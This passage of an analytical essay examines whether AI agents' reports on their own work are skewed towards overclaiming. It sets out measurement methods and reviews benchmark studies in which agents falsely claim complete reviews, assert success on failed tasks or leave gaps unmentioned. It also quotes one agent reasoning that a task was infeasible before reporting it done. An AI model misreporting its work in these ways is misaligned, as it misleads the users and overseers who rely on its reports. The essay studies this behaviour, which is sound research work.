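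This comparison does not require honest errors to be symmetric, the assumption that causes the most trouble for the argument from asymmetry. If people tend to underestimate sums for reasons unrelated to money, they should do so in both situations, and the tendency cancels out when we subtract one rate from the other. The same is true of a hard task, a misleading display or an optimistic outlook, as long as it affects both situations equally.

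The full research involved three sets of experiments with 5,432 people. Exley and Kessler could eliminate errors in addition by removing the selfish motive. Addition is a good choice of task because it leaves little room for honest confusion, so a large number of errors is hard to explain without the selfish motive.

They also studied two more complicated mistakes. One was correlation neglect, which means treating related pieces of information as independent, like counting two newspaper stories based on the same press release as two separate confirmations. The other was anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Selfish motives made these mistakes worse in some cases and reduced them in others.

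The reductions count against the rival explanation that people think less clearly when their own money is at stake, perhaps because the conflict between keeping it and giving it away distracts them. If so, adding a selfish motive should generally increase errors in either direction. Distraction does not easily explain why people sometimes become more accurate. That makes sense if people are less careful when confusion suits them than when it does not.

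The experiments do not show what the participants knew. Exley and Kessler say their results fit with people acting confused to justify selfish behaviour, which could describe someone who knows the right total and pretends not to. But a person might also glance at the sum, reach a convenient answer and sincerely see no reason to check it. Changing the motive would change the error rate in both cases, so the method can show that errors are motivated in the weak sense but not in the strong one.

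The method also cannot identify which individual errors are motivated. In the illustration, one in six of the people who got the sum wrong while money was at stake would have got it wrong anyway, and nothing in their answers distinguishes them from the others.

The main practical difficulty is changing the motive while leaving everything else alone. Nobody can randomly assign psychologists to hope for nonsignificant results, or arrange for a supermarket to gain nothing from an overcharge. The closest substitute in the psychology data would be to sort the p-values by whether the psychologists wanted them to be significant, then check whether the errors tended to favor the result they wanted. Nuijten and colleagues note that statcheck cannot distinguish a paper's main hypotheses from its routine checks, so a person would have to read each paper and decide. With an AI agent, researchers control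 both the task and the reward, so they can change the reward, keep the task the same, and compare the errors directly.

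## Measuring errors in both directions

Before changing an agent's reward, researchers need a way of counting errors that neither creates a skew nor hides one. The natural starting point is the table of outcomes against reports, filled in with counts. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, completes 800 of them, and misreports 10% of its successes and 10% of its failures:

| | Reported success | Reported failure | Total |
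|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 720 | 80 (underclaims) | 800 |
| Task failed | 20 (overclaims) | 180 | 200 |

The agent overclaimed on 20 of 200 failed tasks and underclaimed on 80 of 800 successful ones. Both rates are 10%, so its reports have no skew, although it made four times as many underclaims as overclaims.

On harder tasks, where the same agent completes only 200 of the 1,000, the counts reverse to 80 overclaims and 20 underclaims, even though its error rates have not changed. Greenblatt gives agents very hard tasks, so he would see more overclaims than underclaims even from an agent that misreports failures and successes at equal rates.

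Users may care more about the share of "done" messages that are false, which is 2.7% on the easy tasks and 31% on the hard ones. They can use that share to judge how far to trust a message, but it is a poor measure of skew because it depends heavily on task difficulty.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Both rates still depend on how well an agent can tell success from failure and on which answer it favours when the evidence is unclear. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of juries. Instructions about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" affect how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

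Applied to self-reports, signal detection theory assumes that each finished task gives the agent some amount of internal evidence that it succeeded. Successes produce stronger evidence on average, but some failures produce stronger evidence than some successes. The agent reports success whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for successes and for failures, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the threshold. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the agent leans towards reporting success.

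Nobody can observe this evidence directly, but two proportions are enough to estimate both measures. H is the share of successes that the agent reports as successes, or 1 minus the underclaim rate. F, the overclaim rate, is the share of failures that it reports as successes.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. Some publications omit the minus sign from the second formula, which reverses the meaning of c.

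Suppose an agent reports success on 95% of its successes and 60% of its failures. Since z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.60) is 0.253, d′ is about 1.39 and c is about −0.95. With the same d′ and no lean, the agent would misreport about 24% of its successes and 24% of its failures. The lean therefore cuts the underclaim rate from 24% to 5% and raises the overclaim rate from 24% to 60%. But if the agent completed more than about 92% of its tasks, it would make more underclaims than overclaims, and would look like it undersells its work in a simple count.

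The ratio of the overclaim rate to the underclaim rate is a poor substitute for c because it changes with the agent's ability. For the agent above, the ratio is 12. An agent with the same criterion and a d′ of 3 would overclaim on 29% of its failures and underclaim on 0.7% of its successes, a ratio of about 41. Its ratio is higher even though it misreports less often in both directions and has the same lean.

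These formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal curve, with the same spread for successes and failures. If the spreads differ, d′ will change with the threshold even if the agent's ability to judge its work stays the same. Researchers cannot test this assumption using plain reports of success or failure, so it is sensible to publish the two rates alongside d′ and c. They also cannot tell from the criterion, c, why an agent leans one way, and an honest agent might have good reason to set its threshold away from the midpoint.

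### When agents state a probability

Some researchers ask agents for a percentage instead of a verdict. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. They define overconfidence as the average estimate minus the actual success rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the second agent's estimates averaged 73% and the actual rate was 35%, an overconfidence of 38 percentage points.

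Hard tasks leave more room for overestimates than for underestimates. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks, so its estimates could have been at most 22 points too low on average, but up to 78 points too high.

Kaddour and colleagues therefore also counted errors at matching cut-offs. They classed an estimate as overconfident if it was at least 70% on a failed task, and as underconfident if it was below 30% on a successful task. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates on failed tasks were overconfident and 11% of estimates on successful tasks were underconfident.

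Cut-offs can also mislead. Suppose an agent knows only that it completes 80% of its tasks, so it states 80% confidence every time. Its average overconfidence is zero, but every failure counts as an overconfident error and no success counts as an underconfident one. This effect cannot explain the 62% and 11%, because the models in the study succeeded only 22% to 35% of the time, and an agent that always stated a success rate that low would never reach the 70% cut-off.

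Neither measure shows whether an agent gives higher estimates to the tasks it completed than to the ones it failed. This property is called discrimination and corresponds roughly to d′. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of its tests of agent reliability, reports that stated confidence has come noticeably closer to actual accuracy in recent models, while discrimination has in some cases got worse. An agent could therefore stop overestimating its success overall and still be no better at spotting its own failures.

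The wording of the question also affects the estimates. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs first, the share of overconfident estimates on failed tasks fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by 12 points on faulty solutions and 11 points on correct ones, so the new wording made the agent more pessimistic about both without making it better at telling them apart.

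### Establishing what happened

All of these measures depend on the ground truth. Checking the state of the system works well when a task has a definite end state, such as a refund recorded in a database. The transcript is better for claims about the work itself, such as which files an agent opened. Open-ended work may need human reviewers, who should judge the result before reading the agent's account of it, so that a confident summary does not sway them.

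With any method, researchers have to decide how much an agent must do to succeed. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review study, 32% of runs covered every file by the study's lenient one-line standard, but agents read every unique line in only 19% of runs. An agent that claimed to have read everything in full could therefore be truthful by the first standard and overclaiming by the second. A stricter standard turns some successes into failures, so it tends to add overclaims and remove underclaims. The fairest standard is the one in the agent's instructions, because an agent can't accurately report whether it met a requirement it had no way of knowing.

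Language models may be unreliable at judging from a transcript whether a task succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five models as judges of customer-service conversations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best judge scored 0.64 at telling falsely claimed successes from real ones. Giving judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion.

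Such a judge would add noise and also hide the errors the researchers wanted to count. It would mistake a confident overclaim for a real success, and it might mistake an apologetic underclaim for a real failure. Both reports would then look accurate.

### Coding what the agent reported

Researchers also have to classify the reports, starting with whether the agent wrote them. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents abandon tasks they cannot complete. In one condition, the software around the model filed the notices of abandonment. Researchers who simply counted notices would have credited the agent with correctly giving up on 53 of 64 tasks, although it had written none of the notices.

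The AppWorld data in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* had a related problem. Agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, but the analysis excluded two of the four agent designs because they never recorded a failure. It also excluded 1,042 runs in which the other two designs recorded no status. Among the failed runs with a status, 76% were overclaims. If all 1,042 runs without a status were added to the denominator as failures, the rate would be 49%. Either figure is defensible, as long as readers know how those runs were treated.

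Hedged reports are more common than silence and harder to classify. For its customer-service conversations, the same paper searched the agent's closing message for phrases that assert success or admit failure. Of 1,730 failed tasks, 616 ended with an assertion of success, 753 with an admission of failure or a handover to a human, and 361 with both kinds of phrase or neither. The overclaim rate is between 36% and 56%, depending on how many of the 361 unclear messages count as overclaims. A human reader agreed with the automatic labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 messages, but the sample excluded those labelled ambiguous, so agreement over all messages would probably be lower.

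One solution is to treat a hedge as a middle grade between success and failure, and to calculate everything twice. Suppose the agent from the worked example gives these reports:

| | Plain success | Hedged | Plain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Task failed | 40% | 20% | 40% |

If hedges like "this should work" are counted as reports of success, d′ is 1.39 and c is −0.95, as in the original figures. If they are counted as reports of failure, d′ is 1.29 and c is −0.39. The estimate of the agent's judgement (d′) changes little, but more than half of its apparent lean toward reporting success (c) depends on how the researcher reads the hedges. A skew that appears under only one of the two readings is not a secure finding.

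Counting omissions can change which model looks worse. In the file-review study, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed complete coverage in 10% of its incomplete reviews, by far the lowest rate of any model, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 59%. But Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in another 66%, which Claude Opus 5 never did. The combined rate of misleading reports is therefore 76% for Grok-4.6 and 59% for Claude Opus 5, the lowest of the twelve models. The simplest remedy is to report omissions separately. Researchers who count an unmentioned gap as an overclaim should also count unmentioned completed work as an underclaim, or the coding rule will skew the results toward overclaiming.

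Partly finished jobs are easier to assess piece by piece. If a user asked for ten features, the agent's report contains up to ten claims to check, and it may overclaim some features and underclaim others. If an agent says it reviewed 90 of 100 files but opened only 70, it has overclaimed by 20 percentage points. That figure is more informative than a verdict that the task failed.

### When there are almost no underclaims

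Underclaims may be so rare that a study finds none even though the true rate is above zero. Smyth and colleagues report some of their rates with Wilson intervals, which still work when a count is zero. For no errors in n tasks, the 95% interval runs from zero to 3.84/(n + 3.84). Gemini 3 Pro had 22 successes in the programming study, so finding no underclaims among them would still allow a rate of up to 15%. With 100 successes the limit is 3.7%, and with 500 it is 0.8%. The formula assumes independent results, so these limits are too low if the successes include repeated runs of the same task.

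Finding underclaims requires many successes, which very hard benchmarks don't provide. If systems underclaimed 1% of their successes, researchers would need about 300 successful tasks for a 95% chance of seeing even one underclaim.

An empty cell also makes c infinite, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of reported successes in each row of the table and 1 to each row's total. This makes c finite but dependent on the size of the study. Suppose an agent overclaims on 60% of its failures and never underclaims. With 50 successes and 50 failures, the corrected c is −1.29. With 500 of each, it is −1.67, although the observed rates are identical. Reporting that there were no underclaims in 50 successes, and so a rate of at most about 7%, is less misleading than reporting a precise value of c.

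### Deciding which errors flatter the agent

Before looking at the results, researchers have to decide which errors would flatter the agent. Otherwise they can find a motive for almost any pattern, since a false report of success makes the agent look capable, while a false report of failure might make it look careful or save it further work. Choosing the direction afterwards also doubles the risk of a false alarm. If luck alone would produce an apparent skew towards success 5% of the time and towards failure another 5%, researchers who count either one as evidence of a motive will be wrong 10% of the time when there is no real skew.

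Claiming success usually makes an agent look good, but not always. An agent assigned to find faults in someone else's code may look thorough if it reports one that does not exist. Training can also change which answer is rewarded. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI tried to reduce false claims by training on infeasible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. A model trained that way might learn that declaring a task impossible scores well.

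The most awkward case is a false claim that a task is impossible, the excuse Greenblatt complained about, because the table counts it as an accurate report of failure.

Catching it takes a second table, for tasks that the agent failed and admitted failing:

| | Agent blames the task | Agent blames its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Task was impossible | accurate | undeserved blame |
| Task was possible | false excuse | accurate |

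Here too, the useful figures are rates: the share of possible tasks that the agent wrongly calls impossible, and the share of impossible tasks that it wrongly blames itself for failing. An agent that made both errors at the same rate would just be bad at judging what is possible.

To fill in this table, researchers need both blocked tasks, which can't be completed, and feasible ones. Chen and colleagues built them in pairs. One blocked task, for example, asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. On blocked tasks, they give full credit only if the agent gives up and names the true obstacle. On feasible tasks, where giving up is unnecessary, they count it separately from ordinary failure.

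Without the feasible half, an agent that gave up on every task would get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also searched for better instructions and control software around the model. The version they selected only for giving up on infeasible tasks abandoned 4.4% of the feasible tasks in one set, while a version they also selected for completing feasible tasks abandoned 0.7%. The two searches differed in other ways, so the selection rule may not account for the whole gap.

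It is easier to show that a task is possible than that it is impossible, because one successful attempt with the same tools proves it possible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful attempt had used. Human reviewers checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that just over 94% were impossible. Some models still gave correct answers without the missing tools, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models had learned the datasets. If researchers wrongly label a task impossible, they will record a model's false claim that it couldn't do the task as accurate, so they need separate ground truth for impossibility.

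## What measurements of AI agents have found

Most studies of agents' self-reports examine only tasks that agents failed or left unfinished, so they can find overclaims but not underclaims. A few also cover successful tasks, and these studies matter most for the argument from asymmetry.

### Confident reviews of bad patches

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. 62% of estimates on failed tasks were overconfident, and 11% of estimates on successful tasks were underconfident.

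A second agent gave these estimates, so they are not quite self-reports. In the standard version, it reviewed another agent's patch (a proposed set of code changes) and could read the code but not run the tests. An agent reporting on its own work might be more biased because the result reflects on it, or less biased because its transcript records which parts went badly.

The reviewers could barely tell good patches from bad ones:

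| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reviewing the patch | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing would score about 0.5. With only 22 to 35 working patches per model, none of these scores is clearly better than guessing.

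The asymmetry therefore seems to arise because reviewers give high estimates to almost everything. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity is close to zero and their criterion is heavily biased towards success. There is little sign that they recognised good work and missed only the failures.

The 62% and 11% also include estimates that agents made before anyone had written a patch. Gemini's estimates at that stage averaged 99%. The paper gives no underconfidence figure for the standard review alone.

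Using 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether reviewers favoured patches from their own model:

| Reviewer | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT solved more of the full 100 tasks, so both reviewers may have noticed better work. On average, they gave 73% to their own model's patches and 71% to the other's. That gap is too small for self-preference to explain the overconfidence, although 25 tasks is a small test. The published prompt excerpts also don't identify which model wrote the patch, so the comparison can't show how an agent rates work it knows is its own.

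Instructions to hunt for bugs simply lowered GPT's estimates for working and faulty patches alike, but the results for the other two models are more encouraging. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on faulty patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, though both differences could be due to chance. One patch that failed was a one-line fix meant to make a search identifier available. A standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working, while the bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, found that a later step would still drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

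A model became too pessimistic in one condition, when Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a task. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which is 10 points below its true success rate of 27%. Its estimates fell more on runs that eventually succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points). Half-finished code often looks broken, so this pessimism may be weak evidence about final reports. Claude's average was 61% when it had a finished patch to review.

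### Agents with a command for declaring failure

Probability estimates also differ from the messages that users receive. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) recorded plain claims of success or failure from an agent that operated a desktop computer. The agent attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. It had one command for reporting completion and another for reporting failure, so in principle it could err either way.

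| | Claimed success | Declared failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 267 | 0 | 23 |
| Task failed | 64 | 0 | 7 |

The agent overclaimed on 64 of its 71 failed tasks (90%) and underclaimed on none of its 290 successes. Of the seven failures without a claim, six ended when the agent ran out of steps and one ended when a content filter stopped it.

Most of the overclaims were probably not near misses, though some could have been, because Kumar and colleagues counted any score below 0.99 out of 1 as a failure. The agent's average score over all tasks was 0.829 and it fully solved 80.3% of them, so its failed runs averaged only about 0.13. In 61 of the 64 false claims, the agent did not mention any obstacle.

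This is weaker evidence of asymmetry than it looks, because the agent never used the failure command in roughly 9,100 calls to the model. Its instructions reserved that command for unrecoverable errors and told it not to question the "gate", a stage that decided whether each task was possible before work began. Most of the 23 successes without a claim are probably tasks that the gate correctly refused as impossible.

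The gate wrongly accepted seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the working agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the gate. In a passage from a failed run, it wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible" before reporting that it was done. The agent's instructions could explain this behavior, which would normally suggest a motive in the strong sense. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

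Since the instructions nearly ruled out declaring failure, the absence of underclaims is not informative. By contrast, a much smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks. At most about 17 of those declarations came on tasks it had solved. It solved about 116 tasks, so its underclaim rate was no higher than about 15%, compared with an overclaim rate of up to about 50%. Even 15% may be too high, because the benchmark includes 27 impossible tasks, which an agent solves by correctly declaring them impossible.

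The gate's decisions allow a better comparison of the two kinds of error than the main agent's reports do. It wrongly accepted 7 of the 27 impossible tasks (26%) and wrongly refused none of the possible ones. The gate judges whether a task can be done before anyone has tried it, so neither kind of error involves exaggerating completed work, but its decisions still err towards optimism.

### What the AppWorld counts imply

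*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that agents recorded "success" in 76% of failed AppWorld runs, but it gives no matching figure for underclaimed success. The paper's appendix lists every status the agents recorded, for both successful and failed runs, so that figure can be worked out.

The two agent designs in the analysis recorded "success" 2,014 times and "fail" 454 times. Of the "success" reports, 1,425 were false, so the remaining 589 were true. All 454 "fail" reports appear in the paper's count of honest failures, which leaves none for tasks that succeeded:

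| | Recorded "success" | Recorded "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 589 | 0 |
| Task failed | 1,425 | 454 |

The agents apparently underclaimed none of their 589 successes. If the runs were independent, the true underclaim rate would probably be below 0.7%. Several models attempted the same tasks, so the real upper limit is somewhat higher. The paper's tables also differ by two runs in how they divide the "fail" reports between the two designs, so the data may include one or two underclaims.

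Unlike the OSWorld agent, these agents were clearly willing to declare failure, since they did so hundreds of times. The gap is still very large at the lower overclaim rate of 49%, which includes the runs without a recorded status.

The comparison would be invalid if AppWorld's grader automatically fails any run in which the agent records "fail". Reporting failure would then turn a success into a failure, so nobody could ever observe an underclaim. Anyone using these figures should check this before relying on the zero underclaims. The models are also old, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which are far behind current agents.

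The overclaim rate varied a lot between tasks. It was about 95% for failed tasks involving Spotify and 65% for those involving Amazon. The paper suggests that failure is harder to hide when an agent has to place an order or make a payment than when it mostly looks things up.

The overclaiming rate fell as tasks got harder, from 88% at the lowest of three difficulty levels to 76% and then 70%, whereas Greenblatt saw the worst overselling on very hard tasks. Agents may not realise they have failed an easy task when it goes wrong without obvious errors. At the easiest level, agents that overclaimed made an average of 23 calls to the apps before stopping, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. At the hardest level, agents that overclaimed made more calls than those that admitted failure, 51 against 34, so giving up early doesn't explain the overclaims there.

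*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that carried out business tasks by writing code and almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, mediocre or wrong. Such an agent has an overclaim rate near 100% and an underclaim rate near zero, which is about the largest asymmetry possible. But its reports carry almost no information, since it would have reported success whatever happened. The software raised errors for things like malformed data but seldom for bad business decisions, so the agent could have finished many wrong solutions without seeing an error.

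### Thousands of successes that nobody checked

The other half of *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* covers more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated customer service. It used 9,876 conversations from a benchmark called tau2-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The failed conversations ended differently depending on the type of service:

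| Type of service | Failed conversations | Ended by asserting success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can also see and change the state of the system. A customer whose phone still has no signal is unlikely to accept that the agent has fixed it. One would expect the drop to 3% if the customer's feedback either corrected the agent or deterred it from bluffing, but the figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper treats the result cautiously because only one domain had this feature and that domain may differ from the others in further ways.

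GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. Qwen's reasoning before a false claim was long, but it mostly consisted of arguments that the requested action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

The search of closing messages covered only the failed conversations, so these results don't measure underclaims. Searching the 8,146 successful conversations for apologies and admissions of failure would take little effort, although someone would have to exclude those in which refusing the customer was correct.

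Counting underclaims would be worthwhile. If 10% of the successful conversations ended with the agent reporting failure, there would be about 815 underclaims, more than the 616 clear overclaims. The overclaim rate would still be several times higher than the underclaim rate, but people would have a very different impression of how agents go wrong.

### Unread files

The file-review jobs in OverclaimBench, a test suite by Smyth and colleagues, include checking a billing service for security flaws and vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Each prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, so the agent had an obvious place to mention anything it had skipped.

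Across 1,140 runs with twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. The reports from these 774 incomplete reviews broke down as follows:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly claimed to have covered everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two groups, the misleading reports, together make up 80.4%. The rate reached 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

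In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but told the user that it had read them all in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Most of the overclaims are therefore hard to explain as agents losing track of a few files at the end of a long job.

Claude Opus 5 also gave an honest report in one run of the same proof-checking job. It wrote that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and it called the 113 unread proofs in one folder the main gap in its account.

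Falsely claiming a complete review also tended to hide real problems. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that more checking was needed.

The study can't show an asymmetry, however, because Smyth and colleagues didn't check for underclaimed success. They used a language model to classify the agents' reports, but only for the 774 incomplete reviews. A script labelled the other 366 runs "all files touched", and no one read what the agent had said in them.

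Those 366 reports still exist, so the researchers could easily fill this gap too by checking them for underclaims. If they found none, the true rate would probably be below about 1%, again assuming independent runs.

The 80.4% also comes from demanding jobs, so it is not an estimate of how often agents mislead users about unfinished work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

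A further experiment shows how an overclaim rate can rise while users see fewer overclaims. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models again, with instructions either to delegate parts of the review to other agents or to do everything alone:

| | Worked alone | Had to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs | 600 | 600 |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |
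| Misleading reports | about 276 | about 183 |

Delegation made agents more likely to finish and so reduced misleading reports by about a third. But a larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading. One reason may be that the remaining gaps were smaller and easier to miss, since an agent that delegates has to rely on what its helpers tell it. Smyth and colleagues note that, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them.

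Developers have started to measure false reports by their own models. Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Both labels refer only to overclaiming. OpenAI had tried rewarding honest admissions of failure in training before it released the three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, yet these models gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

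### Reports from real coding sessions

Researchers choose benchmark tasks, and sometimes they choose ones that make agents fail. *SWE-chat* describes a more ordinary sample, a growing collection of coding sessions between agents and open-source developers. It had about 6,000 sessions and 63,000 user messages when the paper was written.

For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues drew a random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the session's records, and another checked the results. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and most of those contained more than one.

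That figure is for reports, each of which can contain many claims. Yang and colleagues also tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims whose accuracy they could establish. They don't state how many of these were wrong, but the detector's published scores imply about 480, or one in five.

An unfaithful claim does not have to be an overclaim. It might misidentify the cause of a bug or credit a change to the wrong file. To see what kinds of mistakes agents make, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong:

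| Type of error | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% |
| Misreported an observation | 13.3% |
| Gave a faulty technical explanation | 12.4% |
| Attributed evidence to the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

Many of the overstated claims followed real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another agent changed a component, passed a build and said everything was in place, but the page in question used different controls. In cases like these, the agent had reason to be optimistic but did not run one more check that would have revealed the error.

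Yang and colleagues' categories don't include understated success. Agents may never understate their success, but the collection method would have hidden most cases anyway, because a claim entered the set only if a user objected to it. Users notice when a supposedly fixed program still crashes, but a user who is wrongly told that a feature doesn't work may just ask the agent to try again. When the agent then reports success, nobody learns that the first attempt had also worked.

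The 45 misreported observations could be more useful because they aren't successes or failures by definition. In one, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. The correct total was 10, and it's not obvious that 14 makes the agent look better. Classifying these errors by whether they made the agent's work look better or worse, much as Rosenthal did with scientists' recording errors, would provide a small two-sided test that doesn't depend on base rates. Users' choice of which errors to challenge would still bias the test.

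Other measurements of real sessions give very different figures because they count different things. The earlier study in which an agent invented sixteen answers from a user found severe overselling in only 1.8% of 8,600 sessions. Overselling counted as severe only if it misled the user flagrantly or with serious consequences, so a false claim that the user could correct at a glance was excluded. The 1.8% is therefore compatible with the 37%, and an honest mistake could easily contribute to the 37% without affecting the 1.8%.

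A still larger analysis, which Smyth and colleagues cite, covered 20,574 sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent's behaviour departed from what the developer wanted. That share has grown over time, but the overall rate of such episodes has fallen, so agents are not necessarily misreporting more often. The researchers found the episodes through developers' complaints, which again made them more likely to detect overclaims than underclaims.

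### Cases of agents underrating themselves

Clear examples of underclaiming are scarce. The best-documented case comes from *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an online post about experiments with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Agents had to recreate existing programs from their documentation and compiled code. They then scored their own work from 0 to 100, without access to the tests that determined the real score.

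Claude Opus 5 underrated itself by 11 to 15 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overrated itself by 7. Opus 5 gave itself 86 on two runs that actually scored 99.5% and 96.7%. According to the post that reported these results, Opus 5 was the first model its tester had found to underestimate its own performance.

This seems to show that at least one recent model errs on the modest side. The scores of all four models in the experiments suggest something less interesting:

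| Model | Average real score | Average error in self-score | Implied average self-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | about +20 | about 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.1 | about +20 | about 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | +7 | about 89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.8 | −11 to −15 | about 82 to 86 |

(The post gives the errors for the first two models as 20%, which the table treats as 20 points.)

The models' real scores span 36 points, but their self-scores all fall between 81 and 89. Every model seems to give itself about 85, which is too high or too low depending on how well it did. Opus 5 could hardly have overrated itself, because its average real score was only about three points below the maximum. Very hard tasks create the opposite problem, since low real scores leave little room for a model to underrate itself.

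On one of the programs, a version of the PHP programming language, the two newer models actually scored 7% and 14.5%, but both guessed about 70%. Opus 5 overrated itself by more than 50 points on this failure, even though it usually underrated itself when it succeeded. A user would also be unlikely to read a self-score of 86 as a report of failure, so the cases where it underrated itself are not underclaims in the sense of reporting finished work as unfinished.

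The wording of the questions may also have mattered. The two older models gave their scores at the end of the task and were told to judge from their "own sense of effort", which could mean how hard they had tried. The newer ones answered a follow-up message asking "How well did you do?" A reader of the post suggested that asking this afterward may imply that something is wrong with the work. Nobody has yet tested both wordings with Opus 5.

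Before starting, the agents in the same experiments also overestimated how long tasks would take, an error that does not obviously flatter them. Across a varied set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 predicted about three times the actual duration and GPT-5.6 Sol about seven times. People tend to underestimate how long tasks will take, and agents that were optimistic about everything should do the same.

This result is hard to interpret. The agents may have learned from human estimates, which would be far too long for them. A long estimate can also make an agent look good by letting it finish ahead of schedule. Even so, the result counts against the idea that agents give overly favourable answers to every question about their own work.

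Kumar and colleagues had a stronger model step in when an agent showed signs of trouble. In several runs, the stronger model told the agent to stop revising work it had already finished. An agent that keeps working on a completed task is underrating its work, treating a success as a failure at least for the moment. Because the agent reports to the user only when it stops, a count of final reports would miss this error.

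### Which results support a claim of asymmetry

Few of these studies looked for both kinds of error under conditions in which both could occur:

| Source | Overclaims | Underclaims | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | 62% of estimates on failed tasks | 11% of estimates on successful tasks | Asymmetry, in predictions about code |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, AppWorld | 76% of failed runs with a status | Apparently none in 589 successes | Asymmetry in older models, if the grader allows underclaims |
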